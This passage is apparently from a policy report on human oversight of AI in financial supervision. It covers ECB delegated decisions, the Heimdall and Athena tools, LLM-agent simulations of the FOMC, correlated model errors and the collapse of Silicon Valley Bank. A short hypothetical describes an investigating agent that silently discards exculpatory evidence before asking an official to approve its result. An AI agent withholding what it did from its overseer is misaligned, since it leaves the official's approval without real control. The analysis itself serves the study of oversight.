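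Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts much of Green's diagnosis but thinks oversight can work if institutions also distrust the overseers. For example, overseers would have to justify their decisions and serve for limited periods. This fits financial supervision quite well because authorities already separate the people who gather evidence from those who decide.

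Green's argument also needs a comparison with officials working without AI. If they make mistakes in 7% of cases, software with a 4% error rate is still an improvement, even if its reviewer catches few errors. An authority can measure the officials' error rate by having them decide a sample of cases without seeing the software's recommendation. Green's demand for evidence before deployment is therefore more persuasive than his suspicion of oversight in general. Publicly reviewing every summarising tool would be excessive, but a public review is reasonable for software that recommends refusing licences or the appointment of directors.

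### Blame without control

Green thinks officials end up in the position that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator has little control over the system but absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

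In 2014, Polish employment offices began using software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, reported in *Automating Society* (2019) that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The explanations included a lack of time and a fear of repercussions from supervisors, although a low figure might also mean that the software was accurate.

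The FSB's three conditions can be used to test whether an official has real control. The official with 200 recommendations a day may be an expert with full access to the original documents, but lacks the ability to intervene because 2.4 minutes is not enough time to read them. An official who needs a manager's consent to reject a recommendation, but not to accept one, lacks the authority. The incentive to intervene is often the weakest of the three. If accepting takes one click and rejecting requires a page of reasons, an official with a backlog will accept. Officials can also blame the software if they accept a bad recommendation, but must take the blame themselves if they wrongly reject a good one.

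When one of these conditions is missing, whoever could have supplied it should bear most of the responsibility. The manager who set the quota of 200 chose, in effect, to let about six errors a day through. That manager should have to sign the quota and the expected error rate, just as the official signs each case. The official should still answer for mistakes that were obvious in the time available, such as approving a candidate whose summary mentioned a fraud conviction.

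The law does not always divide responsibility this way. After *Pintarich*, an Australian official who accepts a recommendation within seconds could legally be the decision-maker despite having almost no influence on the outcome.

Agents make the problem harder because approval may come too late. Suppose an agent investigates a broker in 300 steps and then asks an official to approve a suspension. At step 40, it discarded an email that explained the suspicious trades. The official can reject the suspension, but the file contains no reason to do so. Approval at the end would give the official control only if the agent had to list the evidence it discarded or ask before discarding it.

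## The European Central Bank: committee approval and delegated decisions

The ECB directly supervises 112 banking groups, most of them the largest in their countries, and leaves smaller banks to national authorities. Two committees approve almost half of its supervisory decisions, and senior managers take the rest. Published criteria determine which cases go to the committees and which to managers. These criteria are one possible basis for deciding which cases AI could handle.

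### How silence becomes a decision

Each bank has a joint supervisory team of ECB and national staff that monitors it all year. When the bank makes a request, or the team wants to impose a measure, the team writes a proposal. Specialists in fit and proper checks help if the case concerns a director.

The proposal then goes to the Supervisory Board, which consists of a chair, a vice-chair, four ECB representatives and members from the national supervisors. The board met 16 times in 2025 but took most of its decisions in writing. Members normally have at least five working days to consider a written proposal, and any three voting members can insist on discussing it at a meeting. A bank or candidate that would be harmed by the decision can comment on the draft first, normally within two weeks.

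Finally, the Board sends a complete draft to the Governing Council, made up of the ECB's six executives and the governors of the euro area's central banks. Under the non-objection procedure, the draft becomes a decision unless the Council objects within a period that EU law limits to ten working days, or 48 hours in an emergency.

The ECB works this way because the EU treaties recognise only two ECB decision-making bodies, the Governing Council and the Executive Board. Legislators created the Supervisory Board in 2013 to do the supervisory work, but they could not give it the final say without changing the treaties. The Supervisory Board therefore uses its knowledge of the banks to draft decisions, which the Governing Council then approves.

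In 2025 the Council let through 1,154 decisions, or about five every working day. Governors whose main job is setting interest rates cannot study five bank files a day, so most of the checking has to happen earlier. If AI wrote the draft and no one on either committee read it closely, the software would in effect decide unless a person objected, even though both committees would have formally approved the decision.

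### Why managers now take most decisions

The ECB found early on that it had too many decisions to make them all through this procedure. The ECB's *Decision (EU) 2017/933* (2017) therefore set up a general system for delegating them. It relies on Court of Justice rulings since 1986 that an EU institution may delegate some of its powers if it could not otherwise do its job. For each type of decision, the Governing Council sets the criteria and the Executive Board names the managers who can make it.

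The managers sign the decisions "on behalf of and under the responsibility of the Governing Council", so the Council remains legally responsible for them. Both committees receive a quarterly report on how managers have used the power.

The ECB (2026) counted 2,549 supervisory decisions about individual banks in 2025. Managers took 1,395 of them (55%), and the other 1,154 went through the non-objection procedure. Almost half of the total were fit and proper decisions, and only 4% were yearly reviews in which the ECB sets banks' capital requirements. The total also includes 128 minor operations, such as opening a branch, that the ECB approved by letting a legal deadline pass.

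It is unclear how much time the changes have saved. The ECB's *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (2025) credits digital tools and a fast-track procedure with cutting the average fit and proper assessment from 109 days in 2023 to 97 in 2024, but the average rose to 113 days in 2025. Whatever caused the increase, one year of faster assessments is weak evidence that the tools work. The ECB still intends to delegate more, as the International Monetary Fund has recommended.

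### Mergers, divisions and acquisitions

On 11 January 2026, new EU rules gave supervisors wider powers over banks that merge, split up or buy large stakes in other companies. A month later, the ECB's *Decision (EU) 2026/564* (2026) let managers approve such transactions if the effects are small. The ECB's *Decision (EU) 2019/322* (2019) had already let managers decide on mergers under powers from national law.

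| What the ECB looks at | When a manager may approve |
|---|---|
| Level of capital | It stays above all requirements, buffers and supervisory guidance for at least three years |
| Fall in capital ratios | Less than one percentage point, unless the bank keeps a cushion of at least seven points for three years |
| Level of liquidity | Both main liquidity ratios stay above 110%, and above any higher requirement for that bank, for three years |
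| Fall in liquidity ratios | No more than half, for the group as a whole |
| Management structure (mergers and divisions) | It raises no supervisory concerns |
| Location of the target (acquisitions) | The EU, the wider European Economic Area or a country with equivalent supervision |

Suppose a bank has a capital ratio of 16%, and its requirements, buffers and guidance add up to 13%. A manager can decide on a merger that lowers the ratio to 15.2% if it meets the other criteria. A merger that lowers the ratio to 14.8% has to go to the committees, because the fall is 1.2 points and the remaining cushion is 1.8 points, far below seven.

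Software could check most of this table in seconds. However, the figures are forecasts from the bank's own documents, and a bank that wants quick approval has a reason to be optimistic. The thresholds also determine only who decides. A merger can pass all of them and still be a bad idea, so each merger would still need to be assessed after software had sorted the cases.

Managers may never refuse a transaction. The ECB counts a decision as a refusal if it grants less than the bank requested. It also counts an approval with conditions as a refusal, unless the conditions only restate existing rules, or the bank has agreed to them in writing and they ensure that it complies with the law. The ECB does not explain why refusals stay with the committees. The likely reason is that a refused bank may well sue, so the ECB wants its highest body to have had a chance to object.

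Cases also go to the committees if they are complex, if they are sensitive or if they affect another decision already before the committees. A case is sensitive if, for example, it would set a precedent, attract bad publicity or involve a bank that has been under severe supervisory measures. AI could search the press for signs of controversy. It would have more trouble recognising a precedent, because that depends on what the ECB may want to do in future cases.

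The Executive Board chose Directors-General and Deputy Directors-General to use the new power, according to RegAlert's *Decision (EU) 2026/565* (2026), a summary of the decision that names them. The type of transaction and the bank involved determine which of them decides. Someone near the top of the organisation therefore decides even routine mergers.

### Heimdall and Athena

ECB staff have had an AI tool for fit and proper checks, called Heimdall, since June 2022. It reads the questionnaires that banks submit about their candidates. According to the ECB's *Suptech* (2023), it also translates them, analyses the text and automates parts of the process. Malay Mail (2022) reported that the ECB supervisor Elizabeth McCaul said Heimdall read documents using pre-defined rules and reduced the potential for human error.

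Athena is a search tool for supervisors. It finds, extracts and compares information from news articles, supervisory assessments and bank documents, and can translate them. Central Banking's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2023) reported that Athena would let more than 1,000 supervisors analyse over five million documents. In 2025 the ECB added large language models, so Athena can now also summarise text. Supervisors also have AI assistants for querying data and reviewing documents.

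Thomson Reuters reported that the ECB's supervisory technology consisted of 14 applications and platforms with more than 3,500 users. High use suggests that staff find the tools convenient, but it is little guide to how often the tools are wrong, and the ECB's descriptions of Heimdall and Athena contain no error rates. The lack of error rates is more serious with the upgrade to Athena, because a language model's omissions are harder to predict than the failures of a program that follows fixed rules. Such a program tends to fail in repeated and recognisable ways, for instance on an unfamiliar form.

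The ECB could test Heimdall against staff who read the original files, as the FCA could test its document review. It has plenty of cases to use, since banks notified it of about 5,800 fit and proper cases between 2023 and 2025. It should report the results separately for criminal proceedings and regulatory penalties. These are rare, so average accuracy across the whole questionnaire could be high even if Heimdall often missed them.

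### One approval and one refusal

Suppose an Italian banking group wants to appoint Maria, a retired accountant, to the board of its Slovenian subsidiary. Heimdall translates the questionnaire and lists her five other posts. A supervisor reads her CV, doubts that she has enough time and raises this with the bank. The bank agrees in writing that she will resign from one post before she starts.

Her case can now go to managers. The ECB's *Decision (EU) 2017/935* (2017) sets out the criteria for delegating decisions about directors, and its *Decision (EU) 2021/1438* (2021) revised them. A new director's case normally goes to the committees if she is joining the group's parent company or its largest bank, but the subsidiary is neither. Maria has no criminal record or regulatory penalty, and nothing about the case is complex or sensitive. The condition about her other post does not count as a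 refusal, because the bank has agreed to it and it ensures that she meets the legal requirements.

No manager makes a delegated fit and proper decision alone. Under the first list of managers, in the ECB's *Delegated fit and proper decisions*, approval required both a manager responsible for fit and proper decisions and one responsible for supervising the bank. The ECB's *Decision (EU) 2020/1331* (2020) replaced that list, but managers still exercise the power jointly.

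Suppose the subsidiary proposes Peter instead. Two years ago a securities regulator fined him for concealing losses from clients, and he left the fine out of his questionnaire. A supervisor finds it by searching Athena and tells the bank that the ECB may refuse him. Most banks would withdraw the candidate at this point, as they did with 30 candidates in 2025. This bank thinks the fine was minor and insists on a decision.

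The team drafts a refusal for the Supervisory Board. One member remembers that the Board accepted a candidate with a similar fine last year and asks how this case differs. The team answers that the earlier candidate had disclosed the fine, and adds this to the draft. Peter and the bank then comment on it. The bank blames its lawyers for the omission, but the Board is not persuaded and sends the final draft to the Governing Council. The Council does not object within ten working days, so Peter is refused. The ECB should complete all of this within about four months of receiving the application.

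If the search had missed the fine, Peter's file would have looked much like Maria's and gone to managers for approval rather than to the committee most likely to ask about his past.

### AI that may approve but never refuse

The ECB's criteria suggest a rule under which AI could approve the cases that managers may approve today, and people would handle everything else, including every refusal.

| Case | Who decides now | Who would decide under the rule | Who would probably notice a mistake |
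|---|---|---|---|
| Reappointment with no new facts | Managers | AI | Hardly anyone |
| New director of a smaller subsidiary, with a clean file | Managers | AI | Supervisors, if the director performs badly |
| New chief executive of a parent company | Committees | Committees | Supervisors or the press |
| Refusal of any candidate | Committees | Committees | The candidate, who can challenge it |

One advantage of the rule is that no candidate would lose a job because of software alone. The ECB found no concerns in 59% of its fit and proper assessments in 2025, which would be roughly 990 of that year's 1,672 cases. Even if AI approved only some of these, officials would have more time for difficult candidates. The criteria are also public, and managers have used them for years.

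The ECB could not adopt the rule by itself. Under its delegation system, only managers can receive the power, and legislation would have to authorise automated approvals of individuals. EU case law also limits how much discretion an institution may delegate.

A more fundamental objection is that wrongful approvals can do more harm than wrongful refusals, and nobody appeals them. A director who does not understand the bank's derivatives, or who owes favours to its biggest borrower, may contribute to losses that appear years later. If AI approved 900 directors a year and 1% were unsuitable, nine unsuitable directors would join boards each year. With four-year terms, 36 would be in office at any time if nobody found the mistakes.

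Nobody appeals managers' approvals either, so the AI system's error rate should be compared with the managers' own, which the ECB would have to measure first. But managers have some advantages. They also oversee the bank's supervision, so they may know that its board is weak on derivatives even if the candidate's file does not mention it. Their mistakes would also vary more than those of a single AI system.

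The rule would also put steady pressure on the ECB to make the software more lenient. Every file the AI passed to staff would take time to review and bring complaints about delay, while a wrong approval would cause no visible harm that year. Officials who adjusted the system to fix the problems they noticed would therefore tend to make it approve more.

An early mistake by AI could also persist. Under the current criteria, managers approve a person's reappointment to the same post, even at a parent company, if no important new facts have emerged. If AI took over this task and wrongly approved someone, that approval would become the reason to approve their reappointment.

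A promise that AI would never refuse a candidate would also offer less protection than it seems to. Suppose AI approved clean files in a day while all other candidates waited about 113 days. Banks would soon learn which candidates were quick to appoint, and might stop proposing people with unusual careers, although EU law requires banks to promote diversity on their boards. Officials would also know that the AI had declined to approve each file they received, and might look for a reason to refuse it.

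The ECB could address two of these problems by randomly selecting 100 files that AI would otherwise approve and sending them to officials, unmarked and mixed in with the others. Officials could no longer assume that every file had a problem, and their decisions would show how often they disagreed with the software. The ECB already accepts the idea of checking easy approvals. In January 2026 it introduced a fast track for standardised securitisations, in which banks transfer the risk of loans to investors, and it will check a sample of those approvals afterwards.

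If a reappointment is so routine that nobody needs to look at it, legislators can abolish the approval instead of giving it to AI. Italy changed its law so that reappointed directors no longer need an assessment unless important new facts have emerged. This was the main reason that the ECB's fit and proper cases fell from 2,573 in 2023 to 1,557 in 2024. Legislators can keep the bank's duty to report new facts, and AI could search for facts that the bank had not reported. First appointments are different, because the point of the approval is that someone examines the candidate before they start. A rule that lets AI approve candidates but never refuse them would remove that examination where an error is least likely to come to light.

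### Challenging a decision

Peter or the bank has a month to ask the Administrative Board of Review to look at the refusal. The Review Board is part of the ECB, but its members are independent of it. They examine whether the ECB followed the law and its procedures, and give an opinion. The opinion does not bind the Supervisory Board, which must still take it into account and send a new draft through the non-objection procedure, even if managers made the original decision.

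Between 2014 and 2025 the Review Board completed 44 opinions. It recommended keeping the decision unchanged in 24 cases, changing it or improving its reasons in ten, and withdrawing it in two, once with a new decision in its place. It found the other eight requests inadmissible. It completed only five opinions in 2025, none about a fit and proper decision. The ECB makes more than 2,500 decisions a year, so these few challenges are not enough for it to estimate how often it makes mistakes.

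Peter can also go to the EU's General Court, with or without asking the Review Board first. The court can annul the refusal if the ECB broke the law, got the facts wrong, clearly misjudged them or failed to give adequate reasons, but it cannot appoint him. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. In 2018 the General Court upheld the ECB's refusal to let the chairs of four regional Crédit Agricole banks also serve as executives running them. That dispute was about the meaning of the law, which judges can settle for themselves, but they are more reluctant to overrule the ECB on whether someone's reputation is good enough.

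Unlike Britain's Upper Tribunal, the General Court judges a decision on the facts that existed when the ECB made it, so the ECB's original reasons matter more. In those reasons, the ECB must set out the material facts, the legal grounds and the supervisory considerations, and it can rely only on points that the bank and the candidate were able to comment on.

In Peter's case, the ECB would have to describe the fine and the conduct behind it, explain why his silence about it damaged his reputation, and answer the bank's argument about its lawyers. It could do this even though AI found the fine, provided that a supervisor had read the regulator's original decision. The ECB would be in a much weaker position if it had relied on software that compared Peter with 2,000 earlier candidates and rated him a high risk, because the rating alone would not be an adequate reason. The ECB would have to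 explain how the software produced the rating in enough detail for Peter to dispute it and for judges to check it. After *SCHUFA*, a court might even treat the rating as the real decision.

Peter might never learn that the rating existed. Access to the ECB's file does not cover confidential information, which can include internal documents, and the ECB might classify an AI summary or rating as an internal document. The Review Board is better placed to examine the rating because it works inside the ECB, but it could do so only if the ECB had kept the output, the searches that staff ran and the version of the model. The ECB should keep the same records for approvals. No one is likely to request them at the time, but if the bank fails three years later, investigators will want to know what anyone checked before its directors took office.

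## Simulated rate-setting committees and what a committee adds

The ECB sends its hardest supervisory cases to committees because it believes several people decide better than one. Most experimental evidence for this belief concerns interest-rate decisions, because researchers can recreate them in a laboratory and score the results. Researchers have also built a committee of AI agents that sets interest rates, which gives some idea of what AI can and cannot reproduce.

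### Students as central bankers

Alan Blinder's time as vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve led him to think that committees are slow. Blinder and Morgan (2000) tested this in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* by having 20 groups of five students manage a computer model of an economy. The players chose an interest rate for each of 20 quarters and tried to keep unemployment at 5% and inflation at 2%. At some point in the first ten quarters, demand permanently rose or fell, and random noise made the change hard to spot. Players started each quarter with 100 points. They lost ten for every percentage point by which they missed either target, and ten whenever they changed the rate.

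The students played 20 games alone and 20 as a group. Groups averaged 88.3 points and individuals 85.3. The groups' first rate change went in the wrong direction in 9.5% of games, compared with 15.7% for individuals. To Blinder's surprise, groups did not wait for more data before acting, although their discussions probably took more time. Requiring unanimity instead of a majority made no clear difference. In a second experiment, students had to detect a change in the mix of coloured balls in an urn, and groups had almost the same advantage.

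Economists at the Bank of England ran a similar game with 170 students at the London School of Economics. Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees Versus Individuals*, reported an average score of 68 for the 34 committees and 41 for individuals. This gap is nine times as large as Blinder and Morgan's, partly because the scoring deducted four times as many points for each miss. The individual average also includes the students' first games, when they played less well. They averaged 51 in their last four individual games. Compared with those games, committees lost about a third fewer points, while in Blinder and Morgan's experiment they lost about a fifth fewer than individuals.

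Each committee's rate was the median of its members' votes, so one extreme vote had little effect. This explains only part of the improvement, because committees scored about 13 points more than their median member did alone in the final games. Lombardelli and colleagues attribute the rest to members pooling their judgement and learning from each other's votes. Members did not need to talk to do this, since committees that could discuss the decision scored 67 and those that could not scored 69, an insignificant difference.

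In *Leadership in Groups* (Blinder and Morgan, 2008), 252 students at Berkeley played the original game. Groups again outscored individuals, by 86.6 points to 81.1, and weaker players gained the most from joining a group. After adjusting for ability, groups of eight scored only 1.3 points higher than groups of four. Putting the best individual player in charge did not help. However, these leaders could only announce decisions and break ties, while a real chair usually also sets the agenda.

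### Twelve agents and a chair's proposal

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates, has twelve voting members: seven governors and five presidents of regional Reserve Banks. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) simulates the committee with twelve AI agents, all running on the same LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each agent receives a profile based on a real member's career, speeches and past views on interest rates. It also receives economic data, regional reports, recent news and the committee's last statement. The agent then recommends an interest rate and scores its own confidence.

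Kazinnik and Sinclair represent each agent's view as a bell curve centred on its recommended rate. The width of the curve, its standard deviation σ, depends on the agent's confidence *c*:

σ = 25 × (1 − *c*)/*c* basis points

At 50% confidence σ is 25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and at 85%, a typical figure in the simulation, it is about 4. When an agent hears an argument, it moves its rate towards the one the argument supports, and the narrower its curve, the less it moves.

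The simulated meeting follows the real one fairly closely:

1. The chair names the main difficulty, such as high inflation alongside weak hiring, without giving a preferred rate.
2. Members discuss the economy but not the rate. Junior members speak first, so that senior ones do not influence them.
3. The chair summarises, and each member then names a rate.
4. The chair proposes a rate and may revise it if enough members are uncomfortable.
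5. The members vote. The proposal passes if fewer than half dissent. If a majority dissents, the committee adopts the median of the members' preferred rates.

To find out what the discussion adds, Kazinnik and Sinclair also feed the agents' initial opinions into a mathematical voting model by the economists Riboni and Ruge-Murcia, which involves no discussion. The chair proposes the median view, and members vote for it if it is close enough to their own. If the proposal passes, the result is a fixed blend of the proposal and the committee's median. Kazinnik and Sinclair run this vote 10,000 times with random variation and take the median result.

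### How well the agents predict the Fed

The July 2026 version covers 218 meetings between February 2000 and June 2026. The Fed usually moves its rate in steps of 25 basis points.

| Method | Average error, all meetings (basis points) | Correctly predicted a rise, cut or hold | Average error, 74 meetings with a change (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with discussion | 8.3 | 91% | 12.8 |
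| Same opinions, mechanical vote | 7.5 | 93% | 13.6 |
| Assuming no change | 12.6 | 66% | 37.0 |

The agents predict much more accurately than an assumption of no change would, especially when the Fed changes rates. They tend to underestimate large changes, and their largest error, 66 basis points, was for the emergency cut of March 2020.

The discussion mainly produces agreement. When Kazinnik and Sinclair removed either the chair's opening or the round on the economy, dissent rose by roughly 40%. The discussion does not make the predictions more accurate, since the mechanical vote does about as well. Talking did not improve scores in the London experiment either.

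In *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa, 2025), seven agents revise their predictions after seeing one another's, and they predict the Fed's decisions significantly better than standard LLM methods do. This may be compatible with the previous finding, despite seeming to contradict it, because a debate can beat those methods without beating a simple vote among the same agents.

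GPT-4o may also have memorised the answers, because it can reproduce what the Fed did at 97% of the meetings. Kazinnik and Sinclair argue that the agents do not rely on this. The average error was 8.2 basis points for meetings before the model's training data ended in October 2023 and 9.1 for the 22 meetings since. The small difference is reassuring, but the agents got the direction of the decision right at only 78% of the 23 most recent meetings. That figure was almost as low for 2015–2019, so both periods may simply be harder to predict.

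Forecasts made in advance would settle the matter, but only two could be checked by July. In early April 2026, the simulation predicted a rate cut later that month and a rise in June, and the Fed did neither. A corrected version gets both meetings right, but only in hindsight.

### A good prediction can be a bad decision

At a conference in March 2026, the ECB economist Holm-Hadulla (2026, *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*) criticised the simulation's voting model for dealing only with the level of the interest rate. Central banks also decide what to say about future rates and whether to buy bonds. The median is a natural compromise when members disagree only about a number, but when they disagree about several things at once, there may be no median position and no option that beats every other in a vote.

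Holm-Hadulla also noted that all the agents receive the same information and differ only in their profiles, whereas real officials read different sources and so form different beliefs. The accuracy figures also depend on a favourable test, because Kazinnik and Sinclair reset the simulation to the actual interest rate before each meeting, so errors do not carry over from one meeting to the next. Holm-Hadulla reported much lower accuracy without the reset.

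In the version that Holm-Hadulla discussed, the agents' discussion reduced the average error by 29% compared with the mechanical vote. By the July version, the mechanical vote was slightly more accurate. A result that reverses between drafts probably depends on details of the set-up, so it would be unwise to design a real committee around it.

A more basic limitation is that the simulation's score measures agreement with the Fed, not whether the Fed was right. In January 2022, the Fed kept its rate at about 0.13% although inflation was around 7%. The agents chose 0.42%, which counts as one of their 12 largest errors. Many economists now think that the Fed raised rates too late, so the agents' choice may have been better. The student experiments avoid this problem because the game measures how far unemployment and inflation ended up from their targets.

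### Pressure on the chair and pressure on everyone

The October 2025 draft of *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2025) simulated the Fed's July 2025 meeting, held while President Trump was publicly attacking the Fed's chair. The Fed's target range was 4.25% to 4.50%. Without political pressure, the agents agreed unanimously on 4.42%. With it, they averaged 4.38%, which would have left the range unchanged, but at least one agent dissented in 88% of the runs.

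Almost all the dissents came from the agent representing Christopher Waller, a governor whom Kazinnik and Sinclair considered the likely next chair. They assumed that a candidate for the job would favour lower rates, so they lowered this agent's preferred rate and made it easier for the agent to dissent. They also lowered the rate the chair proposed and gave that proposal less weight. The test therefore shows what would happen if ambition affected a governor this way, but provides no evidence that it does.

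In a better test in the 2026 version, a president demands a rate one percentage point lower. If the demand affects only the chair's proposal, the other members vote the proposal down and the outcome barely changes. If every member hears the demand, the rate falls by about ten basis points, even though the demand contains no economic information.

The committee's resistance to a captured chair is partly built into the simulation, because the median automatically replaces a failed proposal. Real governors may also be less willing to dissent than the simulated members, since none dissented between 2005 and 2022. The comparison still illustrates that a majority vote can overrule one member under improper influence but offers no protection against an influence that reaches every member, such as an AI briefing they all read.

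### Nine members and one mistake

Suppose a supervisory board of nine votes on whether a bank needs more capital, and each member is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least five of them are right is:

P = Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(9−*k*), for *k* from 5 to 9, ≈ 0.90

Here C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of nine. The board is right 90% of the time, although no member is right more than 70% of the time. Suppose that in half of the cases all nine take their answer from the same source, which is also right 70% of the time. The board's accuracy then falls to 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70, or 80%. If the nine members are identical copies of one AI system, the board's accuracy is 70%. This is the arithmetic behind Danielsson and Uthemann's objection to a single engine.

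Independence helps only if members are right more often than not. In an unusual case that misleads most people, each member might have only a 40% chance of being right. A majority vote of independent members would then be right 27% of the time.

Recent measurements support Danielsson and Uthemann's doubts about getting independent answers from several vendors:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Better models may therefore make less independent voters.
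- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested panels of nine LLMs that evaluate answers. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and their majority was right 8 to 22 percentage points less often than independent voters would have been. Giving the more accurate models extra weight recovered little of the loss.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) asked 15 models legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.
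- *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compared stock predictions by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The three were worth 1.03 independent voters, and their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as one model alone.

In the stock study, the number of independent votes is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation between their errors. At the measured correlation of 0.96, three voters are equivalent to 3/2.92, or 1.03, independent votes. The board that shares an answer half of the time has a correlation of 0.5, so by the same formula its nine members are equivalent to 1.8 independent votes.

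None of these studies measured a human committee in the same way. Nine officials with similar training who read the same staff paper also make some of the same mistakes, so a panel of LLMs is not necessarily worse.

Several models can still be useful if the authority looks for disagreement instead of counting votes. In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so when the majority was wrong, at least one model nearly always disagreed with it. An authority could send every case with a disagreement to a person, though with 15 models that might be a large share of cases.

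### Four places for AI on a committee

A board could use AI as an adviser to all its members, as a voter, as a dissenter without a vote, or as a replacement for the whole board. The effect on accountability depends partly on the type of committee. Blinder and Morgan call the Bank of England's rate-setting committee individualistic, because it decides by a true majority vote and has outvoted its own governor. They call the ECB's Governing Council collegial, because it looks for consensus. A published vote reveals more about a member's own judgement on an individualistic committee. The table assumes a board of nine that publishes its votes.

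| Role of AI | Published votes | Minutes | Who answers for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser to all members | Nine human votes that may all rest on one analysis | Should include the AI's analysis and each member's view before reading it | Each member, and whoever approved the AI for this use |
| One voter | Eight human votes and one AI vote | Should give the AI's stated reasons and the version of the model | Eight members for their own votes, and the authority for the AI's |
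| Dissenter without a vote | Nine human votes | Should give the AI's objection and the members' answer | Each member, who cannot claim that nobody raised the problem |
| Whole committee | A count of agents' votes, which may not reflect independent judgements | A complete transcript, though the stated reasons may not be the real ones | Whoever chose the model, the agents' profiles and the voting rule |

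Adviser is the easiest role to give an AI, because the board's members keep their votes. But an adviser who is more accurate than every member can still make the board less accurate. Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time, and all nine members adopt its answer in half of the cases. The board is then right 88% of the time, down from 90%. But if the members previously shared a staff paper that kept the board at 80%, replacing the paper with the AI would improve the board's accuracy. The board can protect its independence by having members record a provisional vote before they read the AI's analysis. The minutes would then show how often members changed their votes after reading it.

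Giving AI a single vote limits its influence and could improve decisions. If an AI that is right 90% of the time replaces one of the nine members, and its errors are independent of theirs, the board's accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. The gain shrinks if the other eight consult the same model. Responsibility is harder to assign when the AI's vote decides the outcome, which would happen in about one case in seven, when the eight people split evenly. A bank facing a €500 million demand could reasonably ask who had cast the deciding vote. The authority could have a named official cast it for the AI, but that person would be answering for a judgement they had not made.

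As a dissenter, the AI looks for the best argument against the decision the board is about to take. Suppose the board would get ten of every 100 decisions wrong. If the AI persuades members to correct five of those ten, but also to change two of the 90 they would have got right, errors fall from ten to seven. The AI should object only when it can point to something specific, such as an overlooked document or a similar bank that the board treated differently, because members will stop reading objections that appear in every case. A written objection strengthens individual responsibility but gives the bank material for an appeal, so some boards may prefer not to have one.

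**Whole committee.** Giving nine agents different profiles does not give them independent knowledge if they all run on one model, though they may look like a board. Whoever writes the profiles also has great power over the result. In one of Kazinnik and Sinclair's scenarios, with rising unemployment and persistent inflation, they replaced four of the twelve agents with either supporters of higher rates or supporters of lower rates. The two committees ended the year 1.68 percentage points apart. Choosing profiles is much like appointing board members, but without any public process. There is also little reason to simulate a meeting if a mechanical vote does as well. A simulated board is more useful for rehearsal, for example to show the real members which objections to expect.

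The dissenter seems the best choice for contested cases because it can improve a decision while nine people remain accountable for it. An adviser is acceptable if members form their own views first.

### From interest rates to supervisory boards

The arithmetic of shared errors applies to any committee, including the ECB's Supervisory Board. A majority should also be able to outvote a member who badly misjudges a bank, much as student committees limited the influence of poor players. The result on group size may carry over too. If four people decide almost as well as eight, an authority could use small panels and have time to decide more cases by group.

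The size of the benefit does not carry over to supervisory boards. The students could learn from the results of their choices within minutes, which supervisors can rarely do. The students also all had the same information, whereas one member of a supervisory board may have inspected the bank and another may remember a similar bank that failed. Discussion could therefore be worth more to supervisors than to the students, though none of these experiments tested that.

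Setting a capital requirement is the supervisory decision most like setting an interest rate, because the result is a number. But a board may accept a lower requirement if the bank stops paying dividends or sells a risky business. The board is then choosing between packages of measures, which may have no median, so Holm-Hadulla's objection applies.

Simulating a supervisory board would also be much harder. Kazinnik and Sinclair could use members' public speeches and 26 years of published decisions. Supervisory boards discuss individual banks in private and generally do not publish how members voted. An authority could build a simulation from its own archives, but outside researchers could not check it.

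Even with full access, the decisions are hard to score, because a bank that survives after the board raises its capital requirement might have survived anyway. An authority could start by testing how well officials read a file, which is easier to verify. It could take files from old cases where a later investigation established what supervisors had missed, and give them to officials who do not know the cases. Some would work alone, some as a board, and some as a board with AI in one of the four roles. The authority would then count how many of the missed facts each group found. This would not measure how well the groups judged what to do about those facts.

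## Silicon Valley Bank: a rescue that needed several authorities

In March 2023, two boards and the US Treasury Secretary had to agree before American authorities could protect every depositor of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). They agreed within a weekend. Supervisors at the Federal Reserve had known of serious weaknesses at the bank for more than a year but had not made it fix them.

### From Wednesday to Sunday

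Most of SVB's customers were businesses funded by venture capital. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and invested most of the new deposits in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in capital. Its chief executive urged clients to "stay calm", which made them withdraw money faster.

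SVB's customers withdrew more than $40 billion on Thursday, and management expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on Friday. Together these were about 85% of the bank's deposits, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its own review. In 2008, customers of Wachovia, a much larger bank, withdrew about $10 billion over eight days, so SVB's withdrawals on Thursday were more than 30 times Wachovia's daily average.

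California's banking regulator closed SVB on Friday. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits up to $250,000 and resolves failed banks, took over the bank but could not sell it quickly. About 88% of the deposits were uninsured, so their owners faced a delay and probably a loss. Several other banks with many large depositors were already struggling to pay out withdrawals.

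On Sunday, New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, which had also suffered a run. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen then allowed the FDIC to protect all deposits at both banks, but not their shareholders or bondholders. The Fed also created a programme to lend to other banks for up to a year, backed by $25 billion from the Treasury.

The FDIC had prepared for a third failure. In the memo *Systemic Risk Exception Recommendation*, Tetrick (2023) also asked the FDIC's board that Sunday for approval to protect depositors at First Republic in case California closed it that day. The bank stayed open until it failed on 1 May.

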